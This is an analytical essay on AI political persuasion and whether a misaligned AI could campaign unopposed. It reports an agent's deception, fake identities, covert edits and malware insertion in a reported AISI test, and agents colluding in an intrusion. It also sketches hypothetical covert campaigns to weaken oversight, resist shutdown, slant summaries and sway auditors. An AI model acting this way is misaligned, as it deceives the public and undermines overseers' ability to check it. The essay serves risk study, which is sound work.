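| An equally persuasive AI | All | 0 |

Equal reach is the least realistic assumption. A debater who held one 14-minute conversation after another could talk to about 34 people in an eight-hour day. If an AI spoke to a million people, the opposing side would need about 29,000 days of debaters' work to hold as many conversations. An opponent with its own AI wouldn't have this problem if the company supplying the AI allowed it to argue that side.

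The effects may not add up either. A debater with 54 words per reply could not refute 37 claims, and in McGuire's experiment a refutation on its own protected people mainly against the arguments it addressed. The debater could therefore do worse than calculated. Speaking last might help, since Chong and Druckman found that most people gave more weight to the later of two messages when time had passed between them.

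### How much is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again. In the three experiments on policies, 2,782 people replied, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations covered by these replies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The 12.9 is a separate estimate from the identical figure in the first experiment. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

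About 14 percent of the AI's effect thus remained. Earlier trials with shorter follow-ups found that a larger share lasted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025) found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month.

These figures suggest that the fading slows down, with much of the change disappearing within weeks and a small part lasting much longer. If an effect lost 60 percent of its size every month, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. The comparison between the two studies is loose because they used different models and issues.

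As with campaign advertisements, it is unclear how much of the effect faded because people forgot and how much because they heard the other side, since the researchers did not control what people heard during those months. The effect on donations had also become undetectable after about four and a half months. Forgetting seems the more likely cause there, because few people campaign against Save the Children.

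A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one 14-minute conversation could still matter, although the shift was in average agreement with a policy rather than in votes. Nobody has yet established whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or just restore what had faded.

### Elections in three countries and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could influence voters' choice of candidate, which earlier research had found hard to change. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved people by about two to three points on a 100-point scale of preference between the two candidates, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025),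 a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*. The largest shift reported in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) was 3.9 points, among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris AI. Bailey and Torres put this at roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements.

Lin and colleagues ran similar trials before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants respectively, according to Scientific American. They also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares participants who talked to an AI supporting a candidate with those who talked to an AI supporting the rival.

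| Election | Candidate | Difference in share who would vote for the candidate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each of these differences combines the effects of two opposing AIs, so it overstates the effect of either one. The pro-Harris AI raised Harris's share by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it, and the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's by 1.4. These shifts would have largely cancelled out in the total vote among all the American participants, even though each person had heard only one side.

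The AI changed preferences mostly among people who opposed its candidate, and it made supporters more likely to say they would vote. A rival AI that won over as many of its own candidate's opponents might cancel out the change in preferences, but the two campaigns together might still raise turnout.

A fourth trial, with about 500 people in Massachusetts, concerned a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The shift was at least ten points on a 100-point scale.

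The trials do not show that effects were larger in these other contests because voters had heard less from the opposition, a finding that would have supported the cancellation explanation. Canada and Poland were in the middle of national campaigns in which both sides were advertising and holding rallies, and participants there had heard plenty of opposing arguments. In all four trials, no opposing persuader answered the AI during the conversation.

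Another possible reason is how much voters already knew about the candidates. Trump had run for president twice before 2024, while Mark Carney had never held elected office when he became Canada's prime minister in March 2025, weeks before the election. Yet the AI was about as effective for Pierre Poilievre, who had been in the Canadian parliament for two decades, as for Carney. Such comparisons are not decisive, because a conversation that favors a familiar candidate can work by providing new information about his rival.

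In the Massachusetts trial, as in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments on ballot measures, the missing party label, voters' limited knowledge and lighter campaigning could each explain a larger effect.

A referee raised related doubts in the study's published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, suggesting that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than other voters. The referee also thought it could be an overreach to conclude from a shift of two or three points that chatbots could influence election results, particularly in prominent national elections where many other messages compete.

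### Will people talk to the chatbot?

A campaign's effect depends on how much a conversation persuades people and how many people have it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

In one experiment, 5,198 people either talked to a chatbot that argued for charging undocumented immigrants the lower tuition that state residents pay, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about five points of that increase remained a month later. In a second experiment on three policies, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as the chatbot.

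These results help explain why AI trials report much larger effects than election campaigns do. An ordinary video can also move opinion by 13 points when the subject is a policy, the viewers are paying attention and the researchers ask for their views straight afterwards. Most of the gap between 13 points in an AI trial and less than one point in a campaign may therefore come from these conditions rather than from the use of AI.

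Chen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI beats experts, but the chatbots were very different. Chen and colleagues used older models and told them to build rapport and listen. Their chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as Hackenburg and colleagues' AI wrote in a single reply. If AI's advantage comes from the amount it can say, there is no reason to expect these chatbots to have it.

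Chen and colleagues then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations. In a second attempt they offered a dollar to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, or about nine in every thousand. If each conversation shifts support by a lasting five points, the effect on everyone who saw the advertisement is:

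0.0088 × 5 = 0.04 percentage points

Shown to 130 million American adults, the advertisement would win over about 57,000 people by Chen and colleagues' estimate.

Chen and colleagues estimated that the chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how they recruited people, compared with $100 for video advertising. Their assumptions heavily favored the chatbot. They assumed that it would keep 100 percent of its effect, but that a video would keep only 1 percent of its survey effect in real advertising. The 1 percent figure was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. The median answer was 14 percent, which would reduce the cost of video advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, well below that of the chatbot.

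So in these trials, people's lack of interest limited the chatbot's influence more than any opponent did. Lack of interest also limited the effect of giving people in China free access to blocked news sites. An AI that people were already using for another reason would not have to attract an audience.

### Warnings about the persuader

Warnings, which cast doubt on the persuader without answering its arguments, fall between an expert opponent and no opponent. Someone can give a warning without knowing what the AI will say, so warning people is much easier than rebutting the AI.

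In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic claim they believed but most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

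*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested two disclosures on 1,500 British adults. One told people that they were talking to an AI, as European Union law has required since August 2026. The other also told them what the chatbot was trying to persuade them of and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

| What people read first | Average shift without it | Average shift with it | Share of the effect removed |
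|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is biased against your party | 1.20 (scale of 0 to 4) | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with the picture of Altman | 1.20 (scale of 0 to 4) | 0.86 | 28% |
| You are talking to an AI | 12.6 (scale of 0 to 100) | 13.1 | None |
| You are talking to an AI, and these are its goal and instructions | 12.6 (scale of 0 to 100) | 6.3 | About half |

The label probably failed because at least 98 percent of participants realized they were talking to an AI even without it. Telling participants the AI's purpose had almost as much effect as an elite debater would have in the arithmetic above, with a tiny fraction of the effort. This disclosure may be less effective on people who have already seen it many times.

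Both warnings appear to have worked partly by making people argue back. People who saw the stronger bias warning wrote and argued more, and people who learned the chatbot's goal reported more counterarguing. A warning can therefore also protect false beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to be truthful, and their warning made people less willing to give up a mistaken view.

An AI can persuade people even when they know that it is trying to. According to Nature Asia, participants in Lin and colleagues' trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a direct test with an AI that argued people out of conspiracy theories. Telling them its aim beforehand did not detectably weaken the effect, and the analysis gave a probability of at least 97 percent that at least half of the effect remained. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice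 also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its goal. People may resent being tricked more than being openly persuaded, but the two experiments also differed in subject, and nobody has tested the parts of the notice separately.

More general preparation may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies with 3,208 people that compared a general warning about AI persuasion with no warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants first took a lesson in which they played a language model in training. The lesson lowered the odds that an AI would then persuade them (odds ratio 0.58), which would reduce a 50 percent success rate to about 37 percent. The result only just reached statistical significance.

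### When a second AI disagrees

No published trial seems to have had the same people hear two AI persuaders argue opposite sides of a question on equal terms, though one may well exist because this literature is growing quickly. Two experiments come fairly close.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories. They then told participants that the AI had misled them, and another instance of the same model rebutted each of its false claims. The AI's arguments had made participants more convinced of the theory, but after the correction they were less convinced than they had been at the start.

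If the two effects had been equal and opposite, belief would have returned to its starting point. But the second AI had large advantages. It knew exactly what the first AI had said, the researchers vouched for it, and the first AI could not reply. The experiment shows that a well-informed correction can reverse what an unopposed AI has just done. It does not show what would happen if two AIs competed for the trust of someone who did not know which was right.

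In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a second AI joined the conversation and objected to what the persuader had just said. The study divided 480 people in Japan equally among four conditions. As the title suggests, it tested conformity, and the objector's change of mind was supposed to bring the participant along. A persuader who controls both AIs can have the second raise objections and then withdraw them, so people may hear two AIs disagree when nobody is opposing the persuader.

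A proper test of cancellation would need one group that hears an AI argue for a policy, one that hears an AI argue against it, one that hears both, and one that has a neutral chat. If the effects add, the average for the group that hears both should equal the neutral group's average plus the two separate effects. Researchers would also have to count individual changes of mind, as a panel survey does.

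## Whether a misaligned AI would persuade unopposed

In the experiments, researchers gave the AI a goal, an audience and a conversation with no opponent in it. Outside an experiment, a misaligned AI would need all three without their help. The argument that it would be unusually persuasive because nobody answers it has five premises:

1. The AI campaigns for a goal.
2. It reaches people whose opinions matter to that goal.
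3. Opposition is absent, weak, late, divided or unaware of the campaign.
4. The lack of opposition makes the AI's effect substantially larger.
5. The effect lasts until someone takes the decision the AI wants.

Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give about a 17 percent chance that all of them are true. If only the fourth premise is false, the AI may still persuade many people, but it would have persuaded nearly as many if it had faced opponents.

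### Would an AI campaign at all?

Persuading people helps with many goals, so an AI could start doing it without being asked. The clearest example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, it gave AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on the real internet. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

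According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent mistakenly believed that infecting the project would give it control of a system in the challenge. So it was spending a few days on a task that people had set, and it needed one approval. A campaign to change public opinion for the AI's own goal would be a much bigger undertaking.

AISI also warns that its test conditions partly enabled the behavior. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that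 Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs, and that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

Models will also campaign for bad causes when people ask them to. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. That shows a gap in the model's safeguards, but the researchers, not the model, chose the goal.

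An AI might even push opinion without planning to. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organization METR, argued in 2021 that it is easier to train a model to convince the people who rate its answers than to train it to explain things correctly, because checking an explanation takes an expert. A model trained on approval may learn to tell people what they want to hear. But that would mostly strengthen the views people already have, so it would be of little use to an AI whose goal is to move everyone in one direction.

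### Reaching people who matter

When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on social media, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the ad talked to it. An AI that runs a popular assistant would not have this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. But most of those conversations are unrelated to the AI's goals, and if an assistant kept bringing up water ownership when people asked for recipes, users would soon complain.

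An AI that people don't already use as an assistant would have to reach them through their feeds and inboxes. Platforms check who is opening accounts, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect those checks to become stricter. They also point out that messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade, so even a very persuasive message achieves little if nobody sees it.

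In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that the cost and slowness of human labor limited such operations, and that AI could remove those limits. They describe a "swarm" of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared aim while varying what they write. The agents would adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and be able to operate on several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas, which would join communities, test messages and repeat whichever worked best.

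The researchers present much of this as a projection and say the harm depends on how platforms, media and governments respond. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) have since written about the risks for Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*.

Sceptics doubt that producing more messages would have much effect. In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that misinformation is already plentiful and that most people consume little of it, so a larger supply would reach few new readers. Mercier had earlier argued in a book that people evolved to be wary of what strangers tell them.

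Barnes accepted a similar evolutionary argument and did not expect short conversations with an untrusted stranger to change what people do in important ways. She worried that AI companions, tutors and assistants would have the time with each person that persuaders have always lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuasion by strangers, and note that an existing relationship can make a message unusually effective. People may stop being wary of an assistant that has given them good advice for a year.

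### Would anyone reply?

People who argue against a capable AI will usually be less persuasive than it is, but they can use AI too. An equally persuasive model that reached the same people could cancel the first AI's effect. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, similarly wrote that the balance between ideologies might not change if all of them had equally powerful persuasion tools, but he expected access to be uneven.

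One cause of uneven access is that a few companies build the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these suppliers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everybody has equal access to the models. If every leading supplier forbade its models to write campaign material about AI regulation, honest campaigners on both sides would lose their best writing tool. A misaligned model that broke the rule whenever nobody was checking could still campaign, so the rule would help cause the one-sided persuasion it was meant to prevent.

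A supplier that deliberately biases its own models is a different problem, because the persuader is then a company with an unusually large audience, and its critics can identify it.

Schroeder and colleagues see another imbalance between malicious swarms and well-meaning ones. Honest groups won't impersonate or deceive people, and social media often reward outrage over careful argument. Opponents of a malicious swarm could therefore lose even with equally good models.

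Secrecy may protect an AI from opposition better than skill does. If an AI uses a thousand personas to complain about a policy, the policy's supporters may answer a few of them without realizing that the same AI runs them all. They may also conclude that the public has turned against them. Schroeder and colleagues call this false appearance of agreement "synthetic consensus", and argue that people often adjust their opinions more to what others seem to think than to evidence.

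Something like this happened on a small scale in the AISI incident. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the proposed code contained malware. The agent argued with him from one account, then from a second, where it claimed to have reviewed the code independently. Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

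So one person's reply was enough, but Demir could test the code. Someone who suspects that a hundred strangers on a forum are one AI has no test that simple. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

An AI persuader seems to gain little by hiding only that it is an AI. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. Hiding its purpose probably helps more, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a notice about a chatbot's goal and instructions removed about half of its effect.

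Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm of thousands of personas could harass journalists, politicians and researchers until some withdraw from public life. An AI could silence critics this way without controlling the police or the broadcasters, though harassment on that scale would also be newsworthy.

Many people would have reasons to reply to an AI's campaign. A company or union that expected to lose heavily would pay for a reply itself instead of waiting for others to do so, so the free-rider problem would matter less. Journalists gain readers by exposing hidden campaigns. Platforms lose business if bots drive users away, although fake accounts also inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms constantly look for suspiciously coordinated accounts, but they expect attackers to learn to imitate genuine movements.

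Public alarm would also work against the AI and could last long after the campaign. It might harm honest people who held the view the AI promoted, because others would suspect them of being bots.

Most of these opponents have to discover the campaign before they can respond to it. A hidden campaign is therefore more likely to meet opposition late than to meet none at all, and an open campaign that threatens a well-organized group will meet opposition almost immediately.

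### Whether AI systems would oppose one another

At present, an AI will usually argue for whichever side its user asks it to, including against another AI. In Costello's experiment on conspiracy theories, a second instance of the same model corrected the first one's false claims. Demir used Claude, a model from the company that built Mythos 5, to help evaluate the agent's code. But in both cases a person asked the AI to respond, so neither case shows that one AI would expose another on its own initiative.

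Two misaligned AIs might have different goals, and each might then gain by exposing the other. But their interests would coincide on some questions. An AI trying to earn money and an AI trying to run experiments might both benefit if people checked on AI systems less often. Neither would have a reason to reveal the other's campaign for weaker checks, even if they had never communicated. The company and the bank in the water sale example stayed silent about the audit for the same reason.

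AI agents have also cooperated actively. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July 2026 evaluation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. So agents from one company can coordinate without permission. But these agents were attacking computers, so the incident is weak evidence of how well they would persuade people or whether a rival company's agents would have joined them.

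AISI saw something similar among its own agents. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

In both incidents the agents had similar tasks, so helping each other made sense. The AI systems of two rival campaigns would have opposite tasks, so they would probably oppose each other on whatever their users were arguing about. It is less clear what they would do if they shared an interest that their users did not know about.

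### How much the silence would add

If the effects of opposing arguments add together, Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that an elite debater's replies would cancel almost two-thirds of the AI's effect, and an equally persuasive AI's replies would cancel all of it. Silencing the opponents would prevent that loss, but it would not make people pay attention, weaken their firm opinions or stop them from forgetting.

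The sceptics base their case on limits of this kind. Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet*, and more briefly in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections. Both pieces predate the experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders. But Simon accepts in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI can persuade people, and he still thinks we aren't close to a world in which it skews election results. He worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions.

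That loss of trust could help a misaligned AI indirectly, because a newspaper that exposes a hidden campaign protects only the people who trust the newspaper.

Barnes thought the risk from persuasion was roughly a tenth as large as the risk from more standard failures to align AI. Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defenses to improve too, so that people's collective judgment would get worse, but not massively. He gave a 5 percent chance that the problem was more important than alignment. Both wrote before the release of ChatGPT.

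They and the sceptics therefore agree that a few messages from an untrusted source will seldom transform anyone's politics. The two sides disagree more about the effect of years of contact with a trusted AI, which an experiment with a single conversation can't measure.

The sceptics are most convincing about national elections, where voters know the parties and both sides campaign. Their reasons apply less well to issues on which people have no firm opinion. An AI could be the first to explain such an issue to them, and a lack of opposition would matter most if it lasted until the decision.

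### How long the effect has to last

An AI that needs a single decision could campaign in the final week, so that the decision came before most of the effect had faded. Delaying the decision would greatly weaken that effect, since the one that Hackenburg and colleagues measured fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in about ten months.

Many public decisions take longer than a week. A bill may go through committees, two chambers and then a court review, and a later government can repeal it, so opponents who start late still have chances to stop or reverse it.

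The AI could respond by repeating itself, and Schroeder and colleagues stress that a swarm can stay active around the clock for years.

### A covert campaign on an obscure rule

Suppose a regulator proposes a rule that companies must keep records of their AI agents' actions for at least five years. A misaligned AI wants to cut the period to 30 days, so that nobody can reconstruct its past actions. It runs thousands of personas that complain about the cost of storing the records. Few people have heard of the rule, and each person it would help would gain only a little, so nobody is watching for a campaign against it.

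If the AI had one conversation with 10 percent of the population, as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average opinion would immediately move by:

0.10 × 12.9 = 1.29 points out of 100

Ten months later, the remaining shift would be:

0.10 × 1.9 = 0.19 points

The uncertainty in the 1.9 gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.33 points. The table shows the same calculation for other audiences.

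| Share of the population reached | Average shift at once (points) | Average shift after ten months (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 6.45 | 0.95 |

Reaching 10 percent is a generous assumption, because few people would spend 14 minutes discussing record-keeping with a stranger online unless someone paid them.

If a second conversation only restored the effect that had faded, holding it just before the decision would bring the average shift back to 1.29 points. If each conversation instead added a permanent 1.9 points, ten would move the people reached by 19 points and the whole population by 1.9. The Bayesian model suggests something in between, with each conversation adding less than the one before. Nobody has tested these possibilities.

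The regulator will probably read the comments people send in rather than measure public opinion, and an obscure rule may draw only 200 comments. An AI that sent 300 more under invented names could make its view look like the majority's without persuading anyone.

People have already done this without advanced AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal American internet rules were fake. There were millions of fakes on each side, so some would have cancelled out in a count of the comments. The report appeared more than three years after the regulator made its decision.

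The fake comments may have had little influence, because regulators are supposed to weigh arguments rather than just count comments. A regulator can also check who sent a comment. This case fits the five-premise argument better than an election does, because opponents may not know there is anything to answer. But the AI would succeed mainly by misrepresenting public opinion to a few officials, and the shift in actual opinion might be too small to matter.

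### An open campaign for AI autonomy

Suppose an AI uses a popular assistant to ask people to support a law that would let AI systems own property and refuse to be shut down, and everybody knows who is asking and what it wants.

Companies, unions, safety groups and politicians would notice the campaign and object, and they could tell other models to write their replies. Even if those models shared the AI's interest in the law, they would have to disobey their users to stay silent. The AI's own developer would have a strong reason to retrain it or switch it off, so an AI that foresaw this might never campaign openly.

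A misaligned AI's best asset would be people who were fond of it. Barnes imagined companies using AI companions to fight regulation. Each companion would appeal to its user's sympathy by seeming afraid of being modified or shut down. Critics would struggle to match this appeal because they have no comparable relationship with the user. But the people most attached to their companions may already support the law. The campaign could also motivate its opponents, as Trump's visits in 2016 brought Clinton more donations than they brought him.

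A law of this kind would take months or years to pass, so opponents would have time to reply. The argument that an AI could persuade people unopposed therefore gives little reason to expect this campaign to succeed.

### One assistant that every side consults

Suppose the town voting on its water utility has a lively campaign, but the company, the residents' group, the local newspaper and most voters all use the same AI assistant. The company asks it for arguments for the sale, and the residents ask it for arguments against. Voters hear from both sides, but one AI has shaped what each side says.

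If the assistant favored the sale, it could promote it without saying so. It could give the residents respectable but dull arguments, leave the most damaging figure out of its summary of the audit, and tell the newspaper that the audit contained nothing unusual. Many people in the town would oppose the sale, but none of them would know that they also had to argue against their own assistant.

A misaligned AI could also promote something that neither side disputed. For example, it might advise both the company and the residents to let an AI system control the pumps. Their messages about who should own the utility might almost completely cancel out, while nobody discussed the pumps.

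Milgrom and Roberts's result offers little protection here, because it assumes that each side knows the truth. If both sides rely on the same incomplete summary, neither can reveal what is missing from it.

A second assistant from another company would help if its information were independent, but it may not be. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could fill the web with text that future models learn from. They point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its main audience seems to be the programs that collect text for AI companies. If several assistants learned from the same false articles, they could all repeat the false claims, and a user who compared them would take their agreement as confirmation.

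Not everyone would defer to the assistant. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, studied transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, for example because they thought it believed whatever people told it. Other users may treat an AI as an authority if they imagine it draws on all available knowledge. Even a few doubters could protect the town if one of them read the original audit and others listened.

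A widely used assistant is also easier to test than a hidden swarm. Researchers can put the same question to it thousands of times while posing as supporters and opponents of the sale, and compare the answers. They would be more likely to miss a slant that appeared only in conversations with particular people, such as members of the town council.

### When a few officials decide

For a small group of officials, the average shift in a population is a poor guide. Suppose that the council, and not the voters, decides on the sale, and that its members oppose it by five to four. The AI needs to change one mind. If each of the five opponents had only a 5 percent chance of changing sides, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is:

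1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, or 23 percent

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 percent of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. If each council member had a 48 percent chance of being won over, instead of 5 percent, the chance of winning over at least one would be about 96 percent. This almost certainly overstates the danger, because council members know more about the utility than a typical survey participant, hear from staff and residents, and have to defend their votes in public. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

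A persuader with a small audience is also easier to counter. Like a council member with the deciding vote, the software maintainer in the AISI incident was the only person whose approval the agent needed. One student's warning was enough to stop the agent.

The most important audience for a misaligned AI might be the people who check AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that such an AI could sway its auditors' judgment. Auditors may spend all day reading explanations the AI wrote, with nobody assigned to argue against them. They are better protected if they also have evidence the AI did not write. For example, AISI discovered its agent's activity when security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.
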